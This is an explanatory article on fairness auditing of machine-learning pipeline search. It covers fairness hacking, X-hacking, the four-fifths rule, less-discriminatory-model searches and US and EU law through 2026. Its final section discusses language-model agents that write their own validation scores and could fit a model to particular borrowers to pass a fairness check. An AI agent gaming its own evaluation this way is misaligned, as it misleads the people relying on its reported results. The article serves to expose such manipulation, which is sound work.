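The demographic parity gaps by race and by sex are both zero, but Black women's approval rate is 20 points below Black men's. This is a different problem from sampling noise in small groups. Even with a million applicants, both gaps would still be zero, and the bank would see the disparity only if it also measured approval rates for each combination of race and sex.

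Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" and, in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), related the search for such groups to an ordinary prediction problem. When a model approves half of all people, a rule that predicts its decisions better than chance from protected attributes alone identifies a group the model treats differently. In the table, the rule "Black men and white women" predicts the decision correctly 60% of the time. Finding the best rule can be computationally hard in the worst case, but the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it as manageable with standard machine learning methods. It also cites experiments from 2019 in which common fairness algorithms often met the constraint for each single attribute while substantially violating it for combinations.

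Weerts and colleagues warn that if an automated tool can't handle combinations of attributes, users may ignore the problem because they would otherwise have to solve it by hand.

### Improving one metric at the expense of another

Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, measured how often a search for one kind of fairness fails on another. They used their method, ManyFairHPO, to tune random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on five datasets: German Credit, Adult, COMPAS, a bank marketing dataset and a dataset of law school applicants. They tried 1,000 configurations in each run and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

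Some searches optimised predictive performance (the F1 score, which combines precision and recall) and one fairness metric. Others optimised performance and all four fairness metrics at once: the demographic parity gap, the equal opportunity gap, an average odds gap, and a measure of individual fairness. The last of these penalises different predictions for people from different groups who had the same true outcome. To measure a conflict, they compared the fronts from two searches:

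contrast(i, j) = H_j(search for j) − H_j(search for i)

H_j is the hypervolume of the front for performance and metric j, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A contrast near zero means a search for metric i does about as well on metric j as a search for metric j itself. The table shows results for random forests.

| Dataset | Metric in the search | Metric used to judge it | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Individual fairness | Equal opportunity gap | 0.234 |
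| Law school | Individual fairness | Average odds gap | 0.202 |
| Law school | Individual fairness | Demographic parity gap | 0.182 |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity gap | Average odds gap | −0.078 |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity gap | Individual fairness | −0.111 |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | −0.171 |

On Adult, the conflict between individual fairness and equal opportunity was larger, at 0.337. A perfect model would satisfy both, so this conflict comes from real models' errors. On COMPAS, searching for demographic parity gave better results on the other metrics than searching for them directly. Robertson and colleagues attribute this to a single model, so the direct searches may just have missed it.

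The law school conflict is weaker in the other direction, at about 0.1. In the appendix's simplified version of the data, 50 of 92 white applicants and 1 of 8 Black applicants are qualified. A perfect model satisfies individual fairness but has a demographic parity gap of 0.42. (The appendix gives 0.34, apparently because it uses the number of unqualified white applicants instead of qualified ones.) Closing that gap requires changing only a few decisions in 100, so it harms individual fairness less.

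Robertson and colleagues also compared two law school models with similar error, one chosen for individual fairness and one for demographic parity. The demographic parity model accepted 13% of Black applicants instead of 8%, which reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 23 to 18 percentage points. By their figures, three of the five extra points were qualified applicants whom the other model had rejected, and two were unqualified applicants. They warn that accepting the unqualified applicants risks a self-fulfilling prophecy, but most of the extra applicants were qualified, so this is a weak example of careless selection.

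Optimising all the metrics together found Pareto fronts about as good as those from separate searches, which suggests that adding fairness metrics does little to worsen the results. Joint optimisation also shows where metrics conflict before anyone chooses a model. Someone still has to decide which metric matters more, and the search has a larger number of noisy scores to select on.

### What accuracy rules out

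A search usually optimises another objective alongside fairness, which should rule out some of these models. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) argues that maximising utility under demographic parity repairs some of the metric's major weaknesses. A model that selects the wrong people within a group loses accuracy, so it will score worse than a model that has the same fairness gap but selects better. The proof by Favier and Calders supports this for demographic parity and equal opportunity, and Weerts and colleagues also expect the crudest cases to be rare on a Pareto front.

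The argument is weaker when the loss of accuracy is smaller. Approving group B at random would lower the bank's accuracy by about 5.3 points, because group B is 20% of its applicants. If group B were 2%, the loss would be about half a point, which a search could easily miss or accept in return for a smaller gap. The effect of levelling down similarly depends on how common the outcome is. Cutting group A's true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.6 would lower the bank's accuracy by at least 8 points, since most of the group's applicants repay, whereas levelling down raised accuracy in the cancer example.

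Constant models can also remain on the Pareto front. Mittelstadt and colleagues' front for Adult ends in one, where demographic parity is perfect. The proof about optimal models also assumes that the search can consider every possible model and has access to each person's true chance of success. A real search chooses among a few hundred trained models, and the best of them may still select people poorly within a group. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) treats individual fairness as an extra constraint because adjusting predictions to reach parity can violate it.

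Accuracy also depends on what the data records. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention patient triage systems that used healthcare costs to measure illness. These systems underestimated the needs of minority patients, who had worse access to care. A search that scored predictions against those costs would count the underestimates as correct.

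## Searching for an evaluation or explanation that passes

A bank can turn a failed fairness check into a pass by changing the measurement instead of the model. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to do this. In inter-metric fairness hacking, an analyst computes several fairness metrics and reports only one that gives the desired result. The bank in the earlier example did this when it reported the average odds difference because its other two gaps were over the limit. In intra-metric fairness hacking, the analyst keeps one metric and changes which sensitive attributes it covers, for example by reporting the gap for sex but not for age.

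The definition of a group offers similar freedom. Suppose group B in the bank's data consists of two smaller groups, B1 and B2.

| | Repaid | Repaid, and the model approves | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Group B1 | 72 | 60 | 83% |
| Group B2 | 48 | 24 | 50% |

Comparing group A with everyone else gives an equal opportunity gap of 0.10. Treating the three groups separately and taking the largest difference gives 0.33. Leaving out B2 gives 0.03, which passes the bank's limit of 0.05. The model's decisions are the same in all three cases. An analyst could defend any of these choices, since merging groups reduces noise, separating them reveals the worst-served group, and B2's rate is unreliable because it is based on only 48 people. A pass obtained by d-hacking depends on a lucky sample, but this one could easily hold up on new applicants.

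### Many metrics and many attributes

Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated both kinds of hacking on a US medical survey. They trained a logistic regression to predict how much healthcare people use, then checked it on 134 yes-or-no attributes. Of the 12 metrics they computed for race, four indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people, so an engineer could pick a metric to support either claim.

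The count of four against eight somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. A group's true negative rate is one minus its false positive rate, so those two metrics contain the same information. The difference in base rates compares how often the outcome occurs in each group, so it describes the data rather than the model. The direction of a gap also means little if the gap is within sampling error.

Testing many attributes creates a different problem, because even if a model were fair on all 134 and the tests were independent, about seven would show a significant gap at the 5% level. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, widening every confidence interval. The table shows its effect on the gaps by race, in percentage points.

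| Metric | Gap | Interval for a single test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

After the correction, only the demographic parity interval excludes zero. (Meding and Hagendorff name the error rate as the one that stays significant, but their own interval for it includes zero.)

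The correction protects a company against false accusations, but it can also help it hide a gap. The racial gap in equal opportunity is significant when race is the only attribute tested, but not once the analyst adds 133 others. A company that wants to report "no significant gap" can therefore do so by testing more attributes. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes and justifying the metric before seeing any results, and always reporting uncertainty intervals. The interval here, −33 to 9 points, shows that the nonsignificant result is not evidence of fairness.

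People can also disagree about fairness metrics without hacking them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to get a medium or high COMPAS risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a score generally can't meet both standards. Meding and Hagendorff use this dispute to illustrate the problem but don't accuse either side of deliberate hacking.

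### One model, 28 evaluations

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) measured how much a fairness score can vary when only the evaluation changes. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers repeat an analysis under every combination of plausible choices and report all the results.

Their task was to predict from census data whether people in the US under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. The sensitive attribute was race, and the metric was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which runs from 0 (equal) to 1. They varied nine design decisions, including the type of model, how to group ages and incomes, which racial groups to drop from the training data, and what cutoff to use for a positive prediction. This gave 61,440 models.

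They then scored every model in 28 ways by combining three evaluation decisions:

- compare white people with everyone else, or compare all racial groups and take the largest difference
- keep every group in the test data, or leave out the groups dropped from training
- use the full test data or one of six subsets, such as only Los Angeles or only US citizens.

This produced 1.7 million scores, and those for a single model typically covered almost the whole scale. The highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart for 94.51% of models, and exactly 1 and 0 for 5.80%. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another.

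Much of this is probably due to very small groups, which can produce extreme gaps by chance. The data has nine racial categories, and the smallest contains about 0.01% of the people. In a subset such as one city, a category may have only one or two members. Merging all the minorities into one group removes these extremes. Some of the perfect scores may be just as uninformative. One subset contains only the area with the largest share of white people, and if its test data included only white people, the gap would be zero by definition.

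I wouldn't expect a spread of 0.9 on a task with two large groups. Simson and colleagues make no general claims from their single case. They strongly discourage some of the options they tested, such as leaving groups out of the evaluation, but included them because published work uses them.

The design decision that mattered most for the fairness score was whether the split into training and test data preserved the mix of outcomes or racial groups. This choice explained 37.5% of the variation by itself and another 31.3% in combination with the cutoff. Few people would think of it as a fairness decision. It is also partly a measurement decision, because it changes who is in the test set.

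An automated search could exploit such a choice without anyone intending it. Suppose a pipeline has an optional cleaning step that removes rare groups, and the software applies it to both the training and validation data. The search could improve its fairness score by removing the people the model serves worst. To prevent this, the evaluation has to stay outside the search space.

Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the whole range of scores and warn against using the analysis to find the best one. Rescoring a finished model in 28 ways takes little compute because it needs no retraining. The log of an ordinary search is a poor substitute for the part of the analysis that varies design choices, because Bayesian optimisation concentrates on settings that scored well and explores few others.

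### Small changes near the limit

Other evaluation choices make much less difference. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records, decision threshold and audit code fixed, and changed only how the computer carried out the calculations. In their main tests, these changes flipped some individual decisions but none of the 228 audit verdicts.

Faster setups that store numbers less precisely did change some verdicts. One setup ran a 24-billion-parameter language model with eight-bit numbers, which can also alter the model's weights slightly. In an audit by sex with a limit of 0.05, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.0567 in the more precise version to 0.0417 in the eight-bit version, which turned a fail into a pass. But the eight-bit version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people as the more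 precise version, it failed too, and they don't conclude that it is fairer.

At the original thresholds, pass or fail results changed only when the limit lay inside the gap's sampling interval. A model whose gap is far from the limit should therefore keep its result. But constrained searches often choose models that barely meet the limit, and the results for those models depend most on minor details of the evaluation.

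### X-hacking: choosing a model for its explanation

Besides checking fairness gaps, a compliance team may want evidence that a model's decisions don't depend much on age or sex. SHAP values are a common source of such evidence. They divide each prediction into contributions from the input features, and a feature's importance is the average size of its contribution.

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, showed that an AutoML search can supply accurate models with very different explanations. X-hacking means picking one of these because its explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. Here the model does change, unlike in fairness hacking, but the analyst chooses it for what it appears to show. The first experiment used 23 datasets with two outcomes:

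1. Train a random forest with default settings and find its most important feature.
2. Run the AutoML tool auto-sklearn for an hour, optimising only accuracy.
3. Keep the models that are more accurate than the random forest.
4. Count how many of them no longer rank that feature among their top three.

In about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models pushed the feature out of the top three, while in another third, almost all of them did. Some models also reversed the direction of an effect. On a heart disease dataset, for example, an analyst could present a more accurate model as evidence that height lowers the risk, without mentioning that other models, including the original random forest, show no such effect or the opposite one.

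The experiment's baseline, a random forest with default settings, is easy to beat. Sharma and colleagues also calculated SHAP values from only 100 test records per dataset, so some features may have changed rank by chance.

Their simulations point to overlapping information as the main cause. If a bank's records contain both monthly salary and annual income, a model can use either one without losing accuracy, and the unused one will look unimportant. When the features are completely independent, shifting importance between them always makes the model less accurate. In a check on sex or ethnicity, low importance for ethnicity may only mean that the model gets the same information from the applicant's address.

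### Making the explanation an objective

In the next experiment, Sharma and colleagues built the desired explanation into the search. The search maximised accuracy and minimised the importance of a chosen feature, using either Bayesian optimisation or random sampling for 12 hours. They targeted the four most important features in each dataset, 92 in total. For 20 of them, neither method found a suitable model that was also accurate enough.

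Bayesian optimisation did better on most of the other features. When it did better, it reached random sampling's best result three hours earlier on average, compared with a lead of about 55 minutes when random sampling did better. Sharma and colleagues summarise this by calling Bayesian optimisation three times faster. That figure seems to compare the two leads rather than the time each method needed, so I would conclude only that guided search usually helps.

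They also timed how long the guided search took to push the top feature out of the top three. It succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, taking less than six minutes on 14 of them and 55 minutes on German Credit. The paper describes this as ten times faster than picking from an ordinary search, but that comparison counts the ordinary search's full hour, even if it found a suitable model early. The guided search also had more processors. It succeeded on about the same share of datasets as the ordinary search, so its main advantage was speed.

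The ordinary search ignores explanations, so someone has to look through its models and pick one for its explanation. The guided search requires someone to make the explanation an objective, which they might do without intending to mislead. For example, a bank sincerely trying to comply with policy might add the rule "age must not be among the top three features." It would then be running much the same search, which could satisfy the rule by shifting importance from age to years of employment.

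### How much freedom an ordinary search leaves

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared how much room two AutoML tools leave for X-hacking. They took all the models that performed nearly as well as the best one and calculated

explanation hackability = 1 − the largest share of these models that rank the same feature in their top k

A score of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature is in the top k for only 40% of the models. Across 28 datasets, the score was close to zero for most with AutoGluon and considerably higher with H2O.

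The difference may not come entirely from the tools' search strategies. Memory problems forced Woźnica and colleagues to limit H2O to 20 models, and they measured importance somewhat differently in the two tools. A score of zero is also less reassuring than they suggest. If every model ranks income in its top three, the score is zero, even if only half of them also rank age there. A bank that wanted to call age unimportant could still choose a model that ranks age outside the top three.

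An honest user who explains only the winning model can mislead people too. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) ran H2O on 35 regression datasets. They plotted how the best model's average prediction changed with one feature, and compared this curve with the average curve of all models whose error was within 5% of the best. Six datasets had only one such model. On 15 of the other 29, less than 70% of the best model's curve lay inside the confidence band around the average.

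That band shows the uncertainty of the average curve, not the range of the individual curves, so even a fairly typical model's curve could fall outside it. Cavus and colleagues propose reporting the average and its band, which would still let readers see that the winning model's explanation is one of several.

### Detecting a chosen explanation

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with access to the raw data run an independent AutoML search and plot a histogram of the explanations it produces. If the explanation the analyst reported lies at the extreme end of the histogram or outside it, the analyst may have picked it deliberately. The reviewer can also compare the analyst's code with the written description and with normal practice in the field to look for unusual steps.

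Neither method can establish intent. A reviewer who questions the most unusual 5% of explanations will suspect about 5% of honest analysts. A dishonest analyst can also go undetected when the desired explanation is common, as it was in the one-third of datasets where nearly every more accurate model demoted the original top feature. The histogram also depends on the reviewer's search space, which may differ from the analyst's.

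Preregistering the analysis plan would give a reviewer something firmer to check against, but Sharma and colleagues note that the plan would have to cover the whole range of models and settings in the search. They present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice, so its prevalence is unknown.

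## Legal thresholds and the search for less discriminatory models

Developers who want a legal basis for a fairness limit often choose 0.80, the ratio in the four-fifths rule. US employment law uses that ratio as a rough guide to which hiring practices deserve a closer look. In a pipeline search it becomes a pass mark, and a model can meet it on the validation set but fall below it among real applicants.

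### The four-fifths rule in employment law

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates between groups. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give an example in which 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit. The ratio is 67/90 = 0.74, which is below 0.80 and so suggests a disparate impact, the legal term for disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral.

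The 80% figure was a compromise. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to California guidance from 1972 and found no official explanation for it. By one account, some of the drafters wanted 70% and others 90%. The drafters also wanted a statistical test, but the officials enforcing the guidance had no practical way to run one. Federal agencies adopted the ratio in their 1978 hiring guidelines, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to prioritize them.

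A disparate impact claim over hiring has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a specific practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The ratio matters only in the first step, and even there courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

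They also show how crude the ratio is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, while one that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is five people at the employer that fails and 170 at the one that passes. The ratio is also unstable in small samples. A firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the disparity.

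### From a rule of thumb to a constraint

Computer scientists turned the guideline into a formula, which popular fairness toolkits then adopted. In the version that Watkins and Chen criticise, a dataset has "disparate impact" if

P(selected given minority group) / P(selected given majority group) ≤ 0.8

The formula doesn't match the guidelines at the boundary, since they apply only to ratios *below* four-fifths and a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes. More importantly, it leaves out the legal judgements around the number. In a claim about firefighters in Brooklyn, a court might have to decide whether to compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The formula also leaves out business necessity and better alternatives. A bank has even less reason to rely on it, because the federal fair-lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule.

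Raghavan and Kim describe the resulting search as finding the most accurate model whose ratio is at least four-fifths. Developers of hiring software often do a similar search by hand. They test a finished model, remove the data that contribute to any significant difference between groups, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. Raghavan and Kim point out that this may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, a way to avoid lawsuits, or both.

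A company can also reach the limit by changing the validation data. In the bank's original table, the model approves 65% of group A and 48% of group B. Within group B, it approves 70% of the people who repaid and 15% of those who defaulted. If the bank added 45 more repaying borrowers from group B to the validation set, the group's approval rate would rise to about 52%, and the ratio of that rate to group A's would rise from 0.74 to 0.80, even though the model would treat every applicant as before.

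### Reaching 0.80 on one sample

A model can get the same pass by chance, without any change to the data. Suppose its true approval rates are 65% for group A and 48% for group B. In a validation set with 200 people from group B, it would approve 96 of them on average, but that number would typically vary by about seven in either direction.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
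| Validation set | 516 of 800 (64.5%) | 104 of 200 (52%) | 0.81 |
| Next 10,000 applicants, on average | 5,200 of 8,000 (65%) | 960 of 2,000 (48%) | 0.74 |

This model has about a 15% chance of measuring at least 0.80. That chance would be about 38% with a tenth as many people and less than 0.1% with ten times as many. Searching through many such models makes a wrong pass more likely, as in the earlier calculation with 20 candidates.

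A court might give little weight to the pass in the table, because approval rates still differ by 12.5 percentage points. That is more than three times the standard error, so a significance test would clearly detect a disparity.

### The argument for a duty to search

Pipeline search has a more constructive legal role in the third step of a disparate impact claim. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out that many models can be equally accurate on the same task but make different predictions. Choosing among them by accuracy alone leaves the disparity between groups largely to chance, as with the chest X-ray classifiers described earlier.

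Greater accuracy can come with more disagreement between models, because more complex models can be more accurate but also more sensitive to arbitrary choices in training. Models would converge if they got close enough to the single best possible predictor, but real models are usually too far from it for that to happen.

This weakens lenders' common defence that their models' disparities are necessary for accurate prediction. The defence fails if another model predicts equally well with smaller disparities. The paper relies on official commentary on US credit law, which allowed a practice with a disparate impact only if it met a business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate".

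Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, go further and argue that companies should have a legal duty to search for such models in employment, housing and credit. They propose that courts could require a company to show that it made a reasonable search before they accept its justification for a model with a disparate impact. Regulators could also require the search during model development. Whether a search is reasonable would depend on its cost, established good practice and the severity of the disparity.

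Their practical argument is strong. Developers already compare many candidate models, so adding disparity to the comparison should often take relatively little extra work. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the computing resources to find a better model. But the proposal requires information about race and sex, which US credit rules generally forbid lenders to collect except for mortgages. Many lenders would have to infer it, which would add another source of error to the measured disparity.

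The claim that a less discriminatory model "almost always exists" needs qualification. Whether one exists depends on how much accuracy a company may lose before the two models stop counting as equivalent. Even if one exists, a search on limited data may not find it.

### What the Upstart monitor found

A dispute over the lender Upstart shows why the definition of equal performance matters. Upstart uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, and its data include borrowers' education. After civil rights groups raised concerns, it agreed in December 2020 to let an independent monitor examine its model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes the case, and two of its writers advised one of the groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.

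The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor then looked for alternatives by training models on every subset of the input features and tuning hyperparameters. It ruled out any that created new disparities for other protected groups.

The monitor judged performance by Upstart's own metric, which combines the risks of default and early repayment. It estimated an uncertainty range for the original model's score and treated alternative models that scored within that range as comparable.

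| | Allowed difference from the original score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 68% uncertainty interval | 10 points | One alternative significantly reduced disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants |
| 95% uncertainty interval | 20 points | Another alternative gave more statistically significant improvements |

Upstart declined to adopt the approach, saying it would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted a model whose performance it knew only to within this range. That is a reasonable point about business needs, but it doesn't show that the models perform equally well.

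In an invented example, the original model has errors of 1,000, 1,010, 980, 1,012 and 1,018 in five rounds of cross-validation, which average 1,004. An alternative whose error is eight points higher in every round averages 1,012, so it falls within the ten-point interval despite being worse all five times. Two models scored on the same borrowers share much of their sampling error, so comparing them round by round measures the difference between them more precisely than the interval around one average does.

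The interval also creates an odd incentive, because a lender with less data has a wider interval and would have to give up more accuracy to adopt a less discriminatory model. Setting the acceptable loss in advance, in money or defaults, would avoid this.

Upstart had already replaced its model by the time the monitor published the viable alternatives to it in September 2022. The two sides never agreed on the method, but both wanted regulators to explain how lenders should search for alternatives and decide whether to adopt them.

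### When the better alternative is a lucky one

A duty to search rewards companies for trying many models and reporting the smallest disparity, a procedure prone to selection bias. In the Upstart case, the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so ten features give 1,023 subsets and 20 give more than a million. The account of the monitorship doesn't mention remeasuring the chosen alternatives on a separate sample. If the monitor measured disparities on the same data it searched, ordinary significance tests would overstate the evidence for an improvement. The effect may be small for a lender with very many applicants, but it would be larger for a small lender following the same procedure.

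Suppose the bank finds 50 models with the same accuracy as its current one, all with a true ratio of 0.74. If any two of them make different decisions on 12% of applicants, the best measured ratio among the 50 will average about 0.80 on the bank's validation set. The bank could document a thorough search and an improvement from 0.74 to 0.80 with no loss of accuracy, although no applicant group would be better off on average.

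A more careful bank might test its chosen model on new applicants and report the true ratio of 0.74. A regulator that compared only the reported improvements would then favour the less careful bank. A claimant who searches for an alternative model to present in court faces the same problem, because the selected model's advantage may disappear on new data.

None of this is a good argument against searching. On test data, the models Fairband selected were fairer than those selected by an ordinary search, even where their validation scores greatly overstated their fairness. The duty would be more useful if it required companies to compare the old and new models on data not used in the search.

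### US credit and employment rules in late 2026

The federal legal basis for a duty to search has become much weaker. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing disparate impact (the "effects test") from its credit regulations, effective 21 July. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the old text dated from 1977, and its removal follows a 2025 executive order against disparate impact liability. The rule also deleted commentary of the kind that *Model Multiplicity* relies on. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes.

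Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. Many mortgage lenders still face disparate impact risk under the Fair Housing Act, as do other lenders under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A bank that makes only unsecured loans is therefore under less federal pressure to search for less discriminatory models than one that makes mortgages.

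On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its hiring guidelines are unconstitutional. The advice, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), would make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The claimant would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, including in its cost, and a reasonably debatable case would not be enough. A claim that depended on a dispute like the one over Upstart's accuracy would probably fail that test. Claimants would also have to search for the alternative themselves, although Black, Koepke and colleagues consider them the people least able to do so.

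The opinion also treats even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, using a fairness-aware search to pick a hiring model that narrows a racial gap could itself be unlawful. *Model Multiplicity* recounts the legal scholar Pauline Kim's opposing argument that when several models are equally accurate, no applicant is entitled to the one that would have accepted them, so choosing the model with the least disparate impact needs no special justification.

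The opinion doesn't bind courts or cover age discrimination claims, and the three-step test remains in the statute. The guidelines containing the four-fifths rule were still in effect when the Justice Department wrote the opinion. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. But the federal personnel office dropped its references to them on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

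Black, Koepke and colleagues suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could write rules requiring companies to address algorithmic discrimination. That now looks unlikely, because Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission has also given up cases based on disparate impact.

### Why EU law has no fixed ratio

EU equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" and isn't an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The definition sets no minimum size for the disadvantage. National courts decide whom to compare and what evidence to accept, so the outcome can vary with the facts of the case.

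In the 1999 case *Seymour-Smith*, the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable disparity, but that a smaller disparity could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. A validation set from one year can't show whether a gap has persisted, and a fairness ratio doesn't measure whether a practice is necessary. A search could still use 0.80 as an internal target in Europe, but reaching it would not establish compliance.

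### Data requirements in audits

A rule based on a model's results with real applicants after deployment would avoid reusing the validation set, but Raghavan and Kim point out that a company never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A bank can compare approval rates among new applicants immediately, but it can't calculate the equal opportunity gap without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. Before deployment, the bank can use past outcomes, but the people in its data may not resemble future applicants.

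New York City's hiring-tool law, in force since 2023, lets an employer use an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes the results. The law sets no passing ratio. Audits rely mainly on data from actual use, but auditors can use test data when there is too little of it for a statistically significant audit. They can also leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

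Data from actual use are normally independent of the search that produced the tool, although a vendor could later use them to build its next version. A new tool has no such data, so its vendor has more freedom to choose favourable test data. Excluding small categories reduces noise but can hide the worst-served groups. Raghavan and Kim note that an audit doesn't protect an employer from a later discrimination claim. They think it shouldn't, because immunity would give companies a stronger reason to manipulate the audit.

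The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evaluation on data the search hasn't used. It classifies most systems that assess creditworthiness, and those that screen job applicants, as high-risk. It distinguishes validation data, which developers use for tuning, from testing data, which provide an independent evaluation before a system goes on the market. Developers must examine their data for biases and document their testing data and the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. But the Act sets no maximum fairness gap and doesn't expressly limit how many times a developer may consult the testing data. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

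## Language-model agents that build and select pipelines

The EU AI Act's distinction between validation and testing data assumes that a developer decides which records are used for each, but software can increasingly make that decision. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it and uses the results to choose what to try next. Given a dataset and a description of the task, it can do everything an AutoML tool does, sometimes better. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) compared agents with AutoML and published methods on 24 machine-monitoring datasets, and the agents performed better.

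An ordinary pipeline search starts with a fixed list of possible pipelines, a fixed data split and a fixed scoring formula. An agent can write any pipeline that runs as code, including features nobody listed in advance. Unless the surrounding software prevents it, the agent also chooses the split and calculates the score. In one setup tested in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), the agent ends each attempt by writing its own validation score to a file. The evaluation is therefore inside the agent's search space by default, although Simson and colleagues' results suggested keeping it outside.

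The agent also sees more than the score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose score fell after it added a second prediction task to a chemistry model. The agent saw in the log that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the model was still improving, so it trained a larger model for longer and did much better. Bayesian optimisation would have recorded only the bad result. Seeing more than the score could also help an agent notice that a lending model has a small fairness gap because it approves nearly everyone. But it could also let the agent find the 120 repaying borrowers in group B and fit the model to them.

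### How much agents lose by trusting validation scores

Most measurements use *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An early model, o1-preview, succeeded in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each and 34.1% with eight. The second figure counts a competition as a success if any of the eight attempts does well enough on the hidden test data, but a real user has to pick one attempt without seeing those results.

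*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of choosing the final pipeline by its validation score. According to the later AIRA2 paper, choosing by test score instead raised the agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that validation scores correctly predicted test performance only 72.2% of the time.

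Brilliantov and colleagues compared five ways of organising the search, using the language model GLM 5.2 on 29 competitions with 24 hours for each. The table shows the percentage of human entries that the agent's pipeline beat. The "best available" pipeline is whichever of the agent's submitted pipelines had the highest test score.

| How the agent searched | Pipeline chosen by validation score | Best available | Difference |
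|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each attempt revises the latest one | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each attempt revises the best-scoring one | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Attempts balance high scores and less-explored pipelines | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

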